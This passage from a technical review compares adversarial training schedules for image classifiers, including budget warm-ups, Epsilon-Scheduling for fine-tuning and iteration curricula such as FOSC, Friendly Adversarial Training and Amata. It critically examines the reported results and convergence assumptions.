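These results seem to conflict with those of Liu and colleagues, whose warm-ups made ResNet-18 slightly more robust at the same budget. The baselines probably explain much of the difference. Even with the better warm-up, their ResNet-18 reached only about 44% robust accuracy, while Pang and colleagues reached 48.51% under AutoAttack without a warm-up. The two groups trained and tested differently, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that a warm-up can make up for weak settings and adds little once the settings are good.

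Fixed budgets remain common. The one-step methods compared in *SORA* (2026) use them. In *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025), Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues describe a fixed budget as the standard practice when adapting an existing network to a new task.

### Vision transformers

A convolutional network applies the same small filters everywhere in an image, so its design already treats neighbouring pixels as related. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and has to learn from data which patches to combine. That makes it more flexible but harder to train, so a warm-up could help it more than it helps a convolutional network.

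Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022), in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, tested one on XCiT-N12, a small transformer with 3 million parameters. They trained it on 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes at a target of 4/255. Training at the fixed budget worked, but the network made little progress in the first few epochs, so they added a linear warm-up. They measured robust accuracy with APGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD from AutoAttack, using cross-entropy loss:

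| Warm-up | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.46% | 30.48% |
| 5 epochs | 52.04% | 32.86% |
| 10 epochs | 54.62% | 33.84% |
| 20 epochs | 56.10% | 34.88% |
| 30 epochs | 56.12% | 34.54% |

A 20-epoch warm-up raised clean accuracy by 7.6 points and robust accuracy by 4.4 points, so it did not simply trade one for the other.

The warm-up's benefit nearly disappeared at full scale. Debenedetti and colleagues trained XCiT-S12 (26 million parameters) on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, shortening the warm-up to 10 epochs because each epoch contained about ten times as many images. The warm-up raised AutoAttack accuracy from 28.70% to 29.36%. Lighter data augmentation, meaning fewer artificial distortions of the training images, then raised it to 38.78%, and a tenfold increase in weight decay raised it to 41.78%. The warm-up accounted for about 0.7 of the 13 points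 gained.

It's hard to say why the effect shrank, because the network, dataset, warm-up length and test attack all changed together. Debenedetti and colleagues also added their changes in a fixed order, so the 0.7 points measure what a warm-up adds to a recipe with heavy augmentation, and their final recipe drops that augmentation.

A warm-up did not fix every failed run either. ConvNeXt-T, a modern convolutional network, failed to train under heavy augmentation with or without a warm-up. It reached 44.44% under the final recipe, which combines the warm-up with light augmentation and high weight decay.

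Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that warm-ups help networks with few built-in assumptions about images, such as transformers, and don't help ResNets. Their small-scale result supports this, but their large-scale result is only slightly better than what Pang and colleagues found for ResNets.

### Fine-tuning a network that is not yet robust

Schedules give their largest gains in fine-tuning. Practitioners often take a backbone (a network already trained on a large dataset), attach a new output layer with random weights, and continue training on a smaller dataset. Most public backbones were trained in the ordinary way and are not particularly robust, so the network has to learn the new task and robustness at the same time.

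Ngnawé and colleagues found that fine-tuning with a fixed budget often greatly reduces clean accuracy. They fine-tuned two transformers, ViT and Swin, on five datasets at fixed budgets from 1/255 to 9/255. Even at 1/255, clean accuracy fell by up to 14% compared with ordinary fine-tuning. At 4/255, the smallest drop was 10%, and in the worst cases the network learned almost nothing about the new task.

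In ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy on held-out images rises from the first epoch. The training curves show that with a fixed budget of 4/255, it stayed near zero until about epoch 10 on Caltech256, a dataset of varied everyday objects. It stayed near zero until about epoch 25 on Stanford Cars, where the task is to identify a car's model, and for more than 30 of the 50 epochs on FGVC-Aircraft, where the task is to identify an aircraft's variant.

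Ngnawé and colleagues measured the delay as the first epoch with more than 5% accuracy, and found that its correlation with the final loss of performance was above 90%. A late start leaves fewer epochs to learn in, and the learning rate decays along a cosine curve, so it is already well below its peak by epoch 30. But a hard task could cause both the delay and the poor final performance, and Ngnawé and colleagues leave open whether the delay is the only cause.

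Their remedy, Epsilon-Scheduling, starts with ordinary fine-tuning and adds the attack later. With a target budget of ε_g, the budget in epoch t is:

$$\varepsilon(t)=\begin{cases}0 & t<T_1\\[2pt] \varepsilon_g\,\dfrac{t-T_1}{T_2-T_1} & T_1\le t<T_2\\[6pt] \varepsilon_g & t\ge T_2\end{cases}$$

The budget starts rising at the first hinge, T₁, and stops rising at the second, T₂. Setting both to zero gives a fixed budget, and setting only T₁ to zero gives an ordinary linear warm-up.

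Ngnawé and colleagues used T₁ = 12 and T₂ = 37 in every 50-epoch run, taking both values from Swin on Aircraft, where the fixed budget had done the most damage. In that setting, ordinary fine-tuning reached 90% of its final accuracy by epoch 11, and the average delay at a fixed budget was around 37 epochs. With a target of 8/255, the budget is zero for 12 epochs, reaches 3.2/255 at epoch 22, and reaches 8/255 at epoch 37, so only the last 13 epochs run at the target. The longest warm-up that Pang and colleagues tested took up much less of training, 20 of 110 epochs.

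### Results across thirty settings

The main experiment combined six backbones with five datasets. Four backbones (ViT, Swin, ConvNeXt and ResNet-50) came from ordinary supervised training. The other two, a ViT and a ConvNeXt, came from CLIP, which trains a network to match images with their captions. The datasets were Caltech256, Cars, Aircraft, a collection of bird species and a collection of dog breeds.

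Besides clean and robust accuracy, Ngnawé and colleagues report a measure of their own, expected robustness, which is the average accuracy over all budgets from zero to the target:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{[0,\varepsilon_g]}=\frac{1}{\varepsilon_g}\int_0^{\varepsilon_g}\mathrm{Acc}_{\varepsilon}\,d\varepsilon$$

They estimate it by testing at every multiple of 1/255 up to the target. For a target of 4/255, the accuracies at 1/255, 2/255 and 3/255 each count for a quarter of the result, and clean accuracy and accuracy at the full target each count for an eighth.

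The following settings show how widely the results vary. Each cell gives clean accuracy, robust accuracy at the target, and expected robustness:

| Backbone and dataset | Target | Fixed budget | Schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin, Aircraft | 4/255 | 7.7% / 4.8% / 6.1% | 73.8% / 32.0% / 53.8% |
| CLIP ConvNeXt, Cars | 4/255 | 2.8% / 1.6% / 2.2% | 90.9% / 74.1% / 84.3% |
| ResNet-50, Cars | 4/255 | 4.2% / 2.9% / 3.5% | 70.0% / 19.3% / 43.4% |
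| Swin, Caltech256 | 4/255 | 80.0% / 57.2% / 69.2% | 85.4% / 56.4% / 72.0% |
| ConvNeXt, Dogs | 4/255 | 68.9% / 31.6% / 50.6% | 78.4% / 26.3% / 53.2% |
| CLIP ConvNeXt, Cars | 8/255 | 1.3% / 1.1% / 1.3% | 90.0% / 55.2% / 77.1% |
| ResNet-50, Caltech256 | 8/255 | 53.6% / 26.8% / 39.9% | 67.6% / 23.0% / 44.0% |

The schedule gave higher clean accuracy and higher expected robustness in all 30 settings at both targets. Robust accuracy at the target was less one-sided. At 4/255, the fixed budget did better in 9 of the 30 settings. At 8/255 it did better in three: Swin on Dogs, and ResNet-50 on Caltech256 and on Dogs, the last by only 0.03 points. (The text of the paper credits the schedule with 28 wins at 8/255, but its own table shows 27.)

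Ngnawé and colleagues tested with 10-step APGD, which is weaker than AutoAttack. They also tested Swin on Cars and Aircraft with AutoAttack, and the scheduled networks lost at most 1.2 points, so the weaker attack does not explain the large gains in those settings.

A bigger concern is that the fixed-budget baseline may have been poorly tuned. Ngnawé and colleagues tuned the learning rate and weight decay for the fixed budget and reused them for the schedule, which ought to favour the fixed budget. But they limited the search to 30 minutes, when one training run took between 15 minutes and an hour, and they selected for clean accuracy. A longer search might have prevented some of the failed runs, as lower learning rates seem to have done on MNIST. The results of failed runs also vary considerably. For Swin on Cars at a fixed 8/255, the paper reports a clean accuracy of 13.2% in one table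 and 6.5% in another. These problems don't come close to explaining a gap of 66 points, but they are a reason to give small differences little weight.

### Which part of the schedule does the work

The schedule differs from a fixed budget in several ways at once. It has a clean phase and a gradual rise, and its average budget is smaller. Ngnawé and colleagues separated these by varying T₁ and T₂ for Swin on Cars:

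| Shape | T₁, T₂ | Clean / robust at 4/255 | Clean / robust at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget | 0, 0 | 60.2% / 31.9% | 6.5% / 3.2% |
| Short warm-up | 0, 12 | 67.7% / 40.2% | 36.2% / 10.5% |
| Rise over the whole run | 0, 50 | 82.3% / 40.3% | 75.4% / 19.9% |
| Early switch | 5, 5 | 64.2% / 29.5% | 4.2% / 2.4% |
| Later switch | 12, 12 | 1.9% / 1.4% | 1.3% / 1.3% |
| Early, quick rise | 5, 25 | 81.1% / 48.6% | 74.8% / 26.0% |
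| Quick rise | 12, 30 | 83.0% / 47.3% | 78.1% / 26.6% |
| Main schedule | 12, 37 | 84.7% / 43.2% | 78.0% / 23.5% |
| Slow rise | 12, 50 | 84.8% / 35.8% | 81.1% / 16.6% |

The budget has to rise gradually. When it jumped from zero to the target at epoch 12, accuracy collapsed and never recovered, a worse result than training without a clean phase. This is consistent with what Shaeiri and colleagues found when they tried and failed to train at a large budget from ordinary weights.

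The clean phase matters less. A budget that rose linearly over the whole run did nearly as well as the main schedule, with 40.3% robust accuracy against 43.2% at 4/255. Clean epochs do run faster, though, because they need no attack.

The table also partly supports the argument for spending time at the target budget. With T₁ at 12, finishing the rise at epoch 30 gave 47.3% robust accuracy at 4/255, finishing at 37 gave 43.2%, and finishing at 50 gave 35.8%. Clean accuracy hardly changed. So once the network has learned the task and trained on some weak attacks, epochs at the full budget are valuable, and the published schedule probably has too few of them. Compared with the main schedule, the quick rise from epoch 5 to epoch 25 lowered clean accuracy by 3.6 points and raised robust accuracy at 4/255 by 5.4 points.

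On the harder tasks, the schedule's gains come from the order of its budgets rather than their smaller average. Ngnawé and colleagues also tried drawing a random budget between zero and the target for each epoch, which averages half the target. The main schedule has about the same average, with 12 epochs at zero, 25 that average close to half the target, and 13 at the full target. Random budgets, however, include large ones right at the start, and they did much worse on the harder tasks. For Swin on Aircraft at 4/255, they gave 30.1% clean and 7.9% robust accuracy, compared with 73.8% and 32.0% for the schedule. For the CLIP ConvNeXt on Cars, robust accuracy was 3.9% with random budgets and 74.1% with the schedule. On the easier Caltech256 task, Swin did almost as well with random budgets as with the schedule.

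T₁ is one of the extra settings that count against a schedule, so Ngnawé and colleagues tested a version that chooses it automatically. This version trains without an attack until validation accuracy settles (with a tolerance of 2% and a patience of 5 epochs), then raises the budget linearly until the last epoch. They tried it with Swin and ConvNeXt on Aircraft, Caltech256 and Cars at both targets. It avoided the failures of the fixed budget, but in all 12 settings its robust accuracy was between 2.2 and 7.4 points lower than with the hand-set schedule, as one would expect from a rule that reaches the target only when training is about to end. On Caltech256, three of its four robust accuracies were also below those of the fixed budget.

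### Backbones that are already robust

If schedules help because the starting weights cannot cope with the attack, they should help less when the weights are already robust. Ngnawé and colleagues repeated the comparison with four backbones that other researchers had trained adversarially on ImageNet. At 4/255 on Aircraft and Cars, the schedule lowered robust accuracy in all eight settings:

| Robust backbone | Aircraft, fixed | Aircraft, schedule | Cars, fixed | Cars, schedule |
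|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 43.3% | 34.8% | 49.3% | 43.4% |
| Swin | 56.5% | 49.9% | 60.1% | 54.2% |
| ConvNeXt | 62.0% | 49.7% | 68.4% | 63.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 41.8% | 36.2% | 45.8% | 44.2% |

For ConvNeXt on Aircraft, the schedule lowered robust accuracy by 12.3 points and raised clean accuracy by only 1.9 points, from 78.3% to 80.2%. The network probably lost some of its initial robustness during the 12 epochs of clean training and could not recover it in the last 13. Results on Caltech256 were close, with robust accuracy changing by 0.2 points for ViT and ConvNeXt.

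At 8/255, the schedule looked better on some tasks. On Cars, the robust Swin's clean accuracy rose from 67.0% to 84.2%, and its expected robustness rose from 50.6% to 63.9%. On Aircraft, however, the robust ConvNeXt's robust accuracy still fell, from 48.0% to 36.5%, and this time its expected robustness also fell, from 62.2% to 57.1%.

A schedule is therefore only a partial substitute for a robust backbone. On Aircraft at 4/255, the ordinary ConvNeXt with a schedule had about the same clean accuracy as the robust ConvNeXt with a fixed budget (78.4% against 78.3%), but its robust accuracy was 24 points lower. The CLIP ConvNeXt was an exception on Cars. With a schedule, its robust accuracy was 74.1%, higher than that of any of the four robust backbones, perhaps because CLIP training used far more images.

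### Ramps in reinforcement learning and graph networks

Two methods from 2026 outside image classification also rely on a rising budget, and in both it keeps training stable. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, and an attacker can distort what the agent observes. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, estimate how well an agent would do under attack from data that ordinary training has already collected. They reweight each recorded sequence of states s and actions a by a product of ratios:

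$$\rho_t=\prod_{k=0}^{t}\frac{\pi^{\mathrm{wc}}(a_k\mid s_k)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(a_k\mid s_k)}$$

Each ratio divides the action's estimated probability under the worst perturbation within the budget by its probability when the agent collected the data. The weight of a sequence is the product of these ratios, so small differences build up quickly. After 50 steps, the weight is about 0.6 if every ratio is 0.99, but about 0.005 if every ratio is 0.9, in which case the sequence contributes little to the estimate. A small budget early in training keeps the ratios near 1. As the agent becomes more robust, perturbations change its actions less, so the budget can grow without destabilizing the estimate.

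Andam and colleagues also added a ramp to their version of SA-ATLA, a method that trains the agent against a learned attacker, and they consider the ramp important for convergence. Their main ablations vary the estimator and the loss but not the ramp, so the size of its effect is unclear.

They also found a bug in the original code for SA-Reg, an older method, that later codebases copied. SA-Reg searches for a harmful perturbation by starting at the true observation, where the gradient is zero, and relying on random noise to move away from it. The bug made the noise almost vanish when the budget was small, so the attack barely worked early in the ramp.

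The other method is for graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a network, such as papers linked by citations. In *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026) use a formula to approximate the worst perturbation and penalize the model for changing its output in response. They raise the budget linearly from zero to its maximum over 50 epochs.

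Mafi and colleagues ramp up the penalty because an untrained model's output contains no information, so a strong penalty early on would only discourage the model from changing that output. When they removed the ramp, training became erratic and both clean and robust accuracy fell, though they give no figures.

### What separates the cases

The starting weights matter most in the fine-tuning results. At 4/255, the fixed budget reached at least 50% clean accuracy in 13 of the 30 settings with ordinary backbones, and in nine of those 13 it also had the higher robust accuracy. The schedule had the higher robust accuracy in all of the other 17. A trial run at the fixed budget is therefore a useful test at this target. If the network learns the task, a schedule will probably raise clean accuracy but may well lower robustness. The test is less reliable at 8/255, where the fixed budget passed 50%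 in only four settings and had the higher robust accuracy in one of them.

Architecture explains less of the schedule's benefit than the contrast between ResNets and transformers suggests. Averaged over the five datasets at 4/255, the schedule raised robust accuracy by 3 points for ResNet-50, 6 for the supervised ViT and 33 for the CLIP ViT. The two ViTs have essentially the same design but were pretrained differently. Despite its small average gain, ResNet-50 went from failure to 70% clean accuracy on Cars, so residual networks can benefit from a schedule when they start from ordinary pretrained weights.

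A schedule is more useful when the target budget is larger, but there is no single budget above which it becomes necessary. Doubling the target from 4/255 to 8/255 cut the average clean accuracy of fixed-budget fine-tuning from 38.2% to 19.4%, while that of the scheduled networks fell only from 76.2% to 69.3%. But the ResNets of Pang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 from random weights at 8/255 without difficulty.

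The remaining disagreement is about what to measure. Expected robustness suits a setting where perturbations of all sizes are equally likely. But an attacker who can use the whole budget has little reason to use less, so robust accuracy at the target budget is the better guide against that attacker. For ConvNeXt on Dogs at 4/255, the schedule has higher expected robustness (53.2% versus 50.6%), but the fixed budget has higher robust accuracy at the target (31.6% versus 26.3%).

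## The case for strengthening the attack at a fixed budget

A budget schedule makes early training easier by changing the problem. The alternative is to hold the budget at its target, start with a less thorough attack, and make it more precise as training goes on, so the network trains on the right problem throughout.

The usual argument is that an untrained network doesn't need a precise attack. In *Amata*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2020) plotted the loss around an MNIST image at several points in training. After one epoch, the loss was so smooth that 2-step and 40-step PGD reached similar values. By the eighth epoch it was steeper, and the 2-step attack reached a much lower loss than the 40-step attack.

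Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, tested the argument by replacing PGD with one-step FGSM for the first 20 of 120 epochs on CIFAR-10. The final network was more robust than one trained on PGD throughout, so strong attacks seem unnecessary early in training and may be harmful. FGSM is safe here only because PGD follows it, since training on FGSM alone had failed when Mądry and colleagues tried it.

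Gupta, Dube and Verma (*Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs*, 2020) went further and replaced the first phase of adversarial training with ordinary training. They concluded that the early attacks were redundant. But training on unmodified images is equivalent to using either the weakest possible attack or a budget of zero, so their result supports raising the budget during training as well as it supports strengthening the attack at a fixed budget.

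### Adding iterations lesson by lesson

In Cai and colleagues' curriculum, lesson l uses PGD with l iterations of size ε/l, starting from the unmodified image. On CIFAR-10, at a budget of 8/255, the last lesson uses 7 iterations. After each epoch, they attack a validation set with the PGD version from every lesson so far and count the images that the model classifies correctly under all of them. When that count has not improved for ten epochs, they restore the best weights and start the next lesson.

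Strengthening the attack during training was intended to prevent overfitting. In one experiment, a network trained on 7-step PGD from the start peaked at around 45% robustness on test images and then declined, while its robustness on training images kept rising.

The first of the basic curriculum's two problems was forgetting. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, a ResNet-50 resisted the 6-step attack almost perfectly after lesson 7, but during lesson 9 its accuracy against the same attack dropped below 10%. Part of the reason may be that each lesson's step size leaves its own pattern, and a network can learn to handle one pattern without the other. Six steps of ε/6 shift every pixel value by a multiple of ε/6, while nine steps of ε/9 shift it by a multiple of ε/9. To prevent forgetting, Cai and colleagues build each batch from equal shares of unmodified images and images from each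 attack used so far.

The networks also did not resist attacks stronger than those in the curriculum. The remedy was to round every pixel value of a test image to 4 bits, which leaves 16 levels instead of 256. At a budget of 8/255, an attacker can then move a value by at most one level.

These are the 2018 results for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. "All attacks" means that an image counts only if it survives PGD with up to 100 iterations, an optimization attack by Carlini and Wagner, and attacks that do not use the network's gradients:

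| Training | PGD up to 7 iterations | All attacks | All attacks, with rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same attack throughout | 45.78% | 45.39% | 46.27% |
| Curriculum | 67.48% | 41.09% | 62.78% |
| Curriculum and mixed batches | 73.36% | 2.85% | 65.93% |

Without rounding, the curriculum made the network less robust than ordinary PGD training did. Mixed batches raised accuracy against the attacks used in training but left almost none against stronger attacks. The headline figure of 65.93% therefore depends on the rounding, which makes the figure unreliable. A rounding function is flat almost everywhere, so it gives gradient-based attacks little useful gradient, and Cai and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers had easily broken rounding when it was the only defence. By 2020, the best AutoAttack result that Pang and colleagues listed for CIFAR-10 without extra training data was 54.39%.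 The 65.93% figure, from two years earlier, is 11 points higher and probably overstates the robustness of a network that scored 2.85% without rounding.

### Measuring how good the attack is

Wang and colleagues object that the number of iterations is an unreliable measure of an attack's strength. Extra steps can overshoot, and the same number of steps can produce a nearly optimal perturbation for one image and a poor one for another. They propose measuring the result directly with what they call the First-Order Stationary Condition, or FOSC. Write g for the gradient of the loss at the perturbed image x + δ. Then:

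$$c(\delta)=\max_{\|\delta'\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\langle \delta'-\delta,\; g\rangle=\varepsilon\|g\|_1-\langle\delta,\,g\rangle$$

The angle brackets denote the dot product, and ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. FOSC estimates how much more the loss would rise if the attacker moved to the best point in the ball and the gradient stayed the same.

For an image with two pixel values, a budget of 8 levels and a gradient of (0.5, −0.25) per level, FOSC is 8 × (0.5 + 0.25) = 6 with no perturbation. Changing the values by 8 and −4 reduces FOSC by 4 + 1 = 5, to 1. Changing them by 8 and −8 reduces it to zero.

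FOSC is never negative, and it is zero when either the gradient is zero or every value with a non-zero gradient has moved as far as the budget allows in the direction that raises the loss. In both cases, the attack can't make further progress by following the gradient, but a perturbation with a higher loss may exist elsewhere in the ball. FOSC also scales with the gradient, so it can be low for an image that the attack has hardly changed if the network is very confident.

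In *dynamic training*, the method that Wang and colleagues built on this measure, PGD stops working on an image as soon as its FOSC falls to a threshold. The threshold falls in a straight line over the epochs t:

$$c_t=\max\!\Big(0,\; c_{\max}\big(1-\tfrac{t}{T'}\big)\Big)$$

On CIFAR-10 they set c_max to 0.5 and T′ to 100 in a 120-epoch run. The threshold is therefore 0.25 at epoch 50 and zero for the last 20 epochs, when nearly every image gets the full ten iterations.

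They compared dynamic training with standard PGD training and with the curriculum of Cai and colleagues, at a budget of 8/255. Each cell gives clean accuracy, accuracy under 20-step PGD, and accuracy under a 30-step version of PGD that uses Carlini and Wagner's loss (CW). These are 2019 results:

| Training | 8-layer network | WideResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 66.31% / 40.02% / 36.33% | 87.3% / 45.8% / 46.8% |
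| Curriculum | 72.40% / 40.12% / 35.77% | 77.43% / 46.06% / 42.28% |
| Dynamic | 72.17% / 42.40% / 37.26% | 85.03% / 48.70% / 47.27% |

Dynamic training gained 2 to 3 points under PGD but less than 1 point under CW. The curriculum gained almost nothing under PGD and lost 4.5 points under CW on the WideResNet, whereas Cai and colleagues had reported an improvement of 20 points or more.

The standard WideResNet is also a weak baseline, because Wang and colleagues took its figures from Mądry and colleagues. A year later, Pang and colleagues trained a WideResNet on ordinary PGD with better settings, and it scored 52.19% under AutoAttack, a harder test than the one in either column here.

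The benefit of strengthening the attack also depended on the size of the budget. When Wang and colleagues trained the 8-layer network at 8/255, the curriculum did about as well as dynamic training against attacks at 2/255 and 4/255, but worse at 8/255. In a second experiment, they trained and tested each network at the same budget, and the advantage of both methods over standard training shrank as that budget fell to 2/255. They attribute this to the attacker's problem being easier in a smaller ball, where even a few iterations solve it well and leave little for a schedule to improve. Budget schedules also bring little benefit when the target budget is small.

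### Stopping the attack once it succeeds

PGD keeps raising the loss after the network misclassifies an image, which can push the image far past the decision boundary and in among images of another class. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, call this a cross-over mixture. They observed it in a small network, where 20-step PGD on images from two CIFAR-10 classes mixed the classes together in one layer's outputs. Such images are hard to fit, and trying to fit them sometimes makes training fail.

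Their remedy, Friendly Adversarial Training, replaces the worst perturbation with the mildest one that still fools the network by a clear margin ρ:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\,y)\quad\text{such that}\quad L(x+\delta,\,y)-\min_{y'}L(x+\delta,\,y')\ge\rho$$

The constraint requires some wrong label y′ to fit the perturbed image better than the correct label y by at least ρ. This is defensible because robust accuracy counts only whether the network is wrong, so a perturbation that barely fools the network lowers robust accuracy as much as one that fools it completely.

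In practice, Zhang and colleagues approximate this by stopping PGD early:

1. Start from the unmodified image.
2. If the network already gives the wrong answer, take a small number of extra steps, between 0 and 3, and stop.
3. Otherwise take one PGD step and check again, up to a maximum of K steps.

An image that the network never gets wrong receives the full attack. As the network becomes more robust, fooling it takes more steps, so the average number of steps rises without a preset schedule. Zhang and colleagues consider this an advantage over the curriculum and dynamic training, which need someone to decide in advance when the attack should get harder. The average jumped at epochs 60 and 90, when the learning rate fell and robustness improved.

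Stopping early also shrinks the perturbation. In the experiments with different budgets, Zhang and colleagues used at most ten steps of ε/10, so an attack that stops after k steps has moved each pixel value by at most kε/10. At a budget of 8/255, an attack that fools the network and stops after three steps has changed each pixel value by at most 2.4/255. With no extra steps, an image that the network already gets wrong does not change at all. The nominal budget stays fixed, but the attack uses only a small part of it for most images at first, and more as the network improves. This makes the method much closer to a budget schedule than its description suggests, with a separate schedule for each image.

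Not all the other methods in this group work this way. Cai and colleagues use steps of ε/l, so every PGD lesson can reach the edge of the ball. Wang and colleagues start each attack at a random point in the ball, so many pixels are far from their original values before the first step.

The 2020 results fit this interpretation. Zhang and colleagues trained a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 at two nominal budgets and compared it with the same standard baseline that Wang and colleagues had used:

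| Training | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD | CW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 8/255 | 87.30% | 45.80% | 46.80% |
| Friendly, 8/255 | 89.34% | 46.13% | 46.82% |
| Friendly, 16/255 | 87.00% | 49.86% | 48.65% |

Doubling the nominal budget from 8/255 to 16/255 reduced clean accuracy by only 2.3 points, compared with 16 points in fixed-budget training by Ding and colleagues. Such a small drop is hard to explain if the attacks were using the whole budget.

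Early stopping also allowed training at larger nominal budgets. Standard training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 broke down above about 0.06 (15/255). Friendly training still worked above that budget, but with three extra steps it also got worse above 0.09 (23/255). Zhang and colleagues suggest raising both the number of extra steps and the budget during training, which would turn the method into an explicit budget schedule.

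In *Improving Adversarial Robustness Through Progressive Hardening*, Sitawarin, Chakraborty and Wagner (2020) independently developed a similar method, Adversarial Training with Early Stopping, to address the collapse at large budgets that also motivates budget warm-ups. Their attack maximizes the loss under an additional limit on the example's difficulty, and training moves from easy examples to harder ones.

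A later version of the paper, renamed *SAT* (Smooth Adversarial Training), justifies the curriculum by analysing the curvature of the loss. This justification is similar to the optimization argument for budget schedules.

### Trading a few large steps for many small ones

Ye and colleagues designed Amata to save computation. The number of iterations rises in a straight line over T epochs, and the step size falls so that their product stays equal to a constant τ:

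$$K_t=K_{\min}+(K_{\max}-K_{\min})\frac{t}{T},\qquad \alpha_t=\frac{\tau}{K_t}$$

The CIFAR-10 experiments used a budget of 8/255, τ = 20/255, and between 2 and 10 iterations. The first epoch therefore uses two steps of 10/255, and the attack approaches ten steps of 2/255 by the end. Each early step is larger than the whole budget, so if the attack starts from the unmodified image and the first step increases a pixel's value, the projection reduces the change from 10/255 to 8/255. If the gradient then changes sign, the second step takes the change to −2/255. This search is crude, but unlike the early-stopped attacks, it uses the full budget.

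#### The schedule as a control problem

Ye and colleagues justify the rising schedule with optimal control theory, which studies how to steer a changing system at the lowest cost. The system here is the network's weights θ, and the controls are the attack's step size and number of iterations. The goal is to minimize the final adversarial loss Φ plus a charge γ for every iteration:

$$\min_{\alpha_s,\,K_s}\;\Phi(\theta_{\text{end}})+\int \gamma K_s\,ds$$

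Pontryagin's maximum principle gives a condition that the best controls must satisfy at every moment: they maximize a quantity that weighs their benefit to the final loss against their immediate cost. Solving this for a real network is impractical, so Ye and colleagues work out an example with one weight θ and one input x:

$$\ell(\theta,x)=\frac{\theta^2}{2}-\frac{(x-\theta)^2}{\theta^2+1}$$

The attacker starts at x = 0 and wants to raise the loss. The highest loss is at x = θ, where the second term vanishes and leaves θ²/2, so the most robust weight is θ = 0. As training moves θ towards zero, the denominator θ² + 1 shrinks and the loss curves more sharply in x. The best step size is (1 + θ²)/2, which gets smaller as θ does. Because the number of iterations is τ divided by the step size, the best schedule is:

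$$K^*(t)=\frac{2\tau}{\theta_0^2e^{-2t}+1}$$

With a starting weight of θ₀ = 3 and τ = 5, this gives:

| Training time t | Weight θ | Step size α* | Iterations K* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 5.00 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 8.6 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.51 | 9.8 |

The number of iterations rises from 1 towards 10, as Amata's does, but this is not evidence that the extra iterations help. The gradient at x = 0 is 2θ/(θ² + 1), and multiplying it by the best step size gives exactly θ, so the attack reaches the worst input in its first step at every stage of training and the remaining steps do nothing. K* rises only because the step size falls while the product of K and the step size stays fixed. If the attacker could choose them separately, one iteration would be best throughout.

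Ye and colleagues' derivation also requires τ to be larger than 1 + θ₀², which is 10 here, so it does not cover the example's τ of 5. Even with a τ above 10, the first step would be the only useful one. The example does support using a smaller step size as the loss becomes steeper.

#### What Amata achieved

The accuracy results are better evidence. Ye and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs with several methods in 2020:

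| Training | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 2 steps | 90.16% | 31.70% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 85.27% | 47.31% |
| Friendly | 89.30% | 41.34% |
| Dynamic (FOSC) | 85.29% | 47.75% |
| Amata, 2 to 10 steps | 85.52% | 47.62% |

Amata matched 10-step PGD in about 62% of the training time, though its lead of 0.31 points is too small to count as an improvement in robustness. On Caltech256, Amata scored 28.3% under a 20-step PGD attack, compared with 28.5% for training with 20-step PGD throughout. On MNIST, increasing the number of iterations exponentially worked no better than increasing it linearly.

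The comparison with 2-step PGD overstates the benefit of Amata's schedule. Ye and colleagues give a step size of 2/255 for PGD on CIFAR-10, so two steps can cover only half the perturbation budget. Their MNIST results have the same problem. There, 10-step PGD gave 68.07% robustness and Amata gave 91.47%, but ten steps of 0.01 cover only a third of the 0.3 budget. These baselines had smaller perturbations as well as fewer iterations, so the gap doesn't measure the value of extra iterations alone.

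### What the convergence theorems assume

Ye and colleagues also prove a convergence theorem. If L is the average worst-case loss and training runs for T updates, then:

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla L(\theta_t)\|^2\;\le\;4\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\beta\Delta}{T}}+5L_{\theta x}^2\,\delta^2$$

The left side is the average squared gradient, which is small when training has nearly settled. On the right, σ measures the noise from training on batches, Δ is how far the loss starts above its minimum, β limits how quickly the gradient of L changes with the weights, and L_θx limits how quickly the weight gradient changes with the input. The first term disappears as the length of training, T, grows, but the second does not.

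The meaning of the second term depends on δ, which the paper defines in two ways. In the main text, δ is the largest distance between an adversarial example and its original image, so the error stays large even when the attack is perfect. In the proof, δ is the distance between the perturbation that the attack finds and the worst one. Under that definition, a better attack gives a smaller error, and a weak attack early in training can only make the guarantee worse. The theorem therefore implies that a rising schedule does limited damage, but it gives no reason to prefer such a schedule to a strong attack throughout training.

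Wang and colleagues prove a similar theorem for dynamic training, with an error term of 2L_θx²δ/μ, where δ is now a bound on FOSC. Both proofs assume that the loss is strongly concave in the input, which means it forms a single rounded hill within the ball around each image. μ measures how strongly the loss curves.

Standard image classifiers do not satisfy this assumption. A ReLU network divides the input space into regions, and inside each region its class scores are linear functions of the image. Cross-entropy applied to linear scores is convex, meaning it curves upwards or not at all, so it can't be strongly concave anywhere inside a region. PGD also reached many different perturbations when Mądry and colleagues restarted it, which contradicts the idea of a single peak.

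Wang and colleagues defend the assumption by citing distributionally robust optimization, a related problem in which a penalty on perturbation size can make a smooth loss concave. PGD training has no such penalty, only a hard limit on perturbation size.

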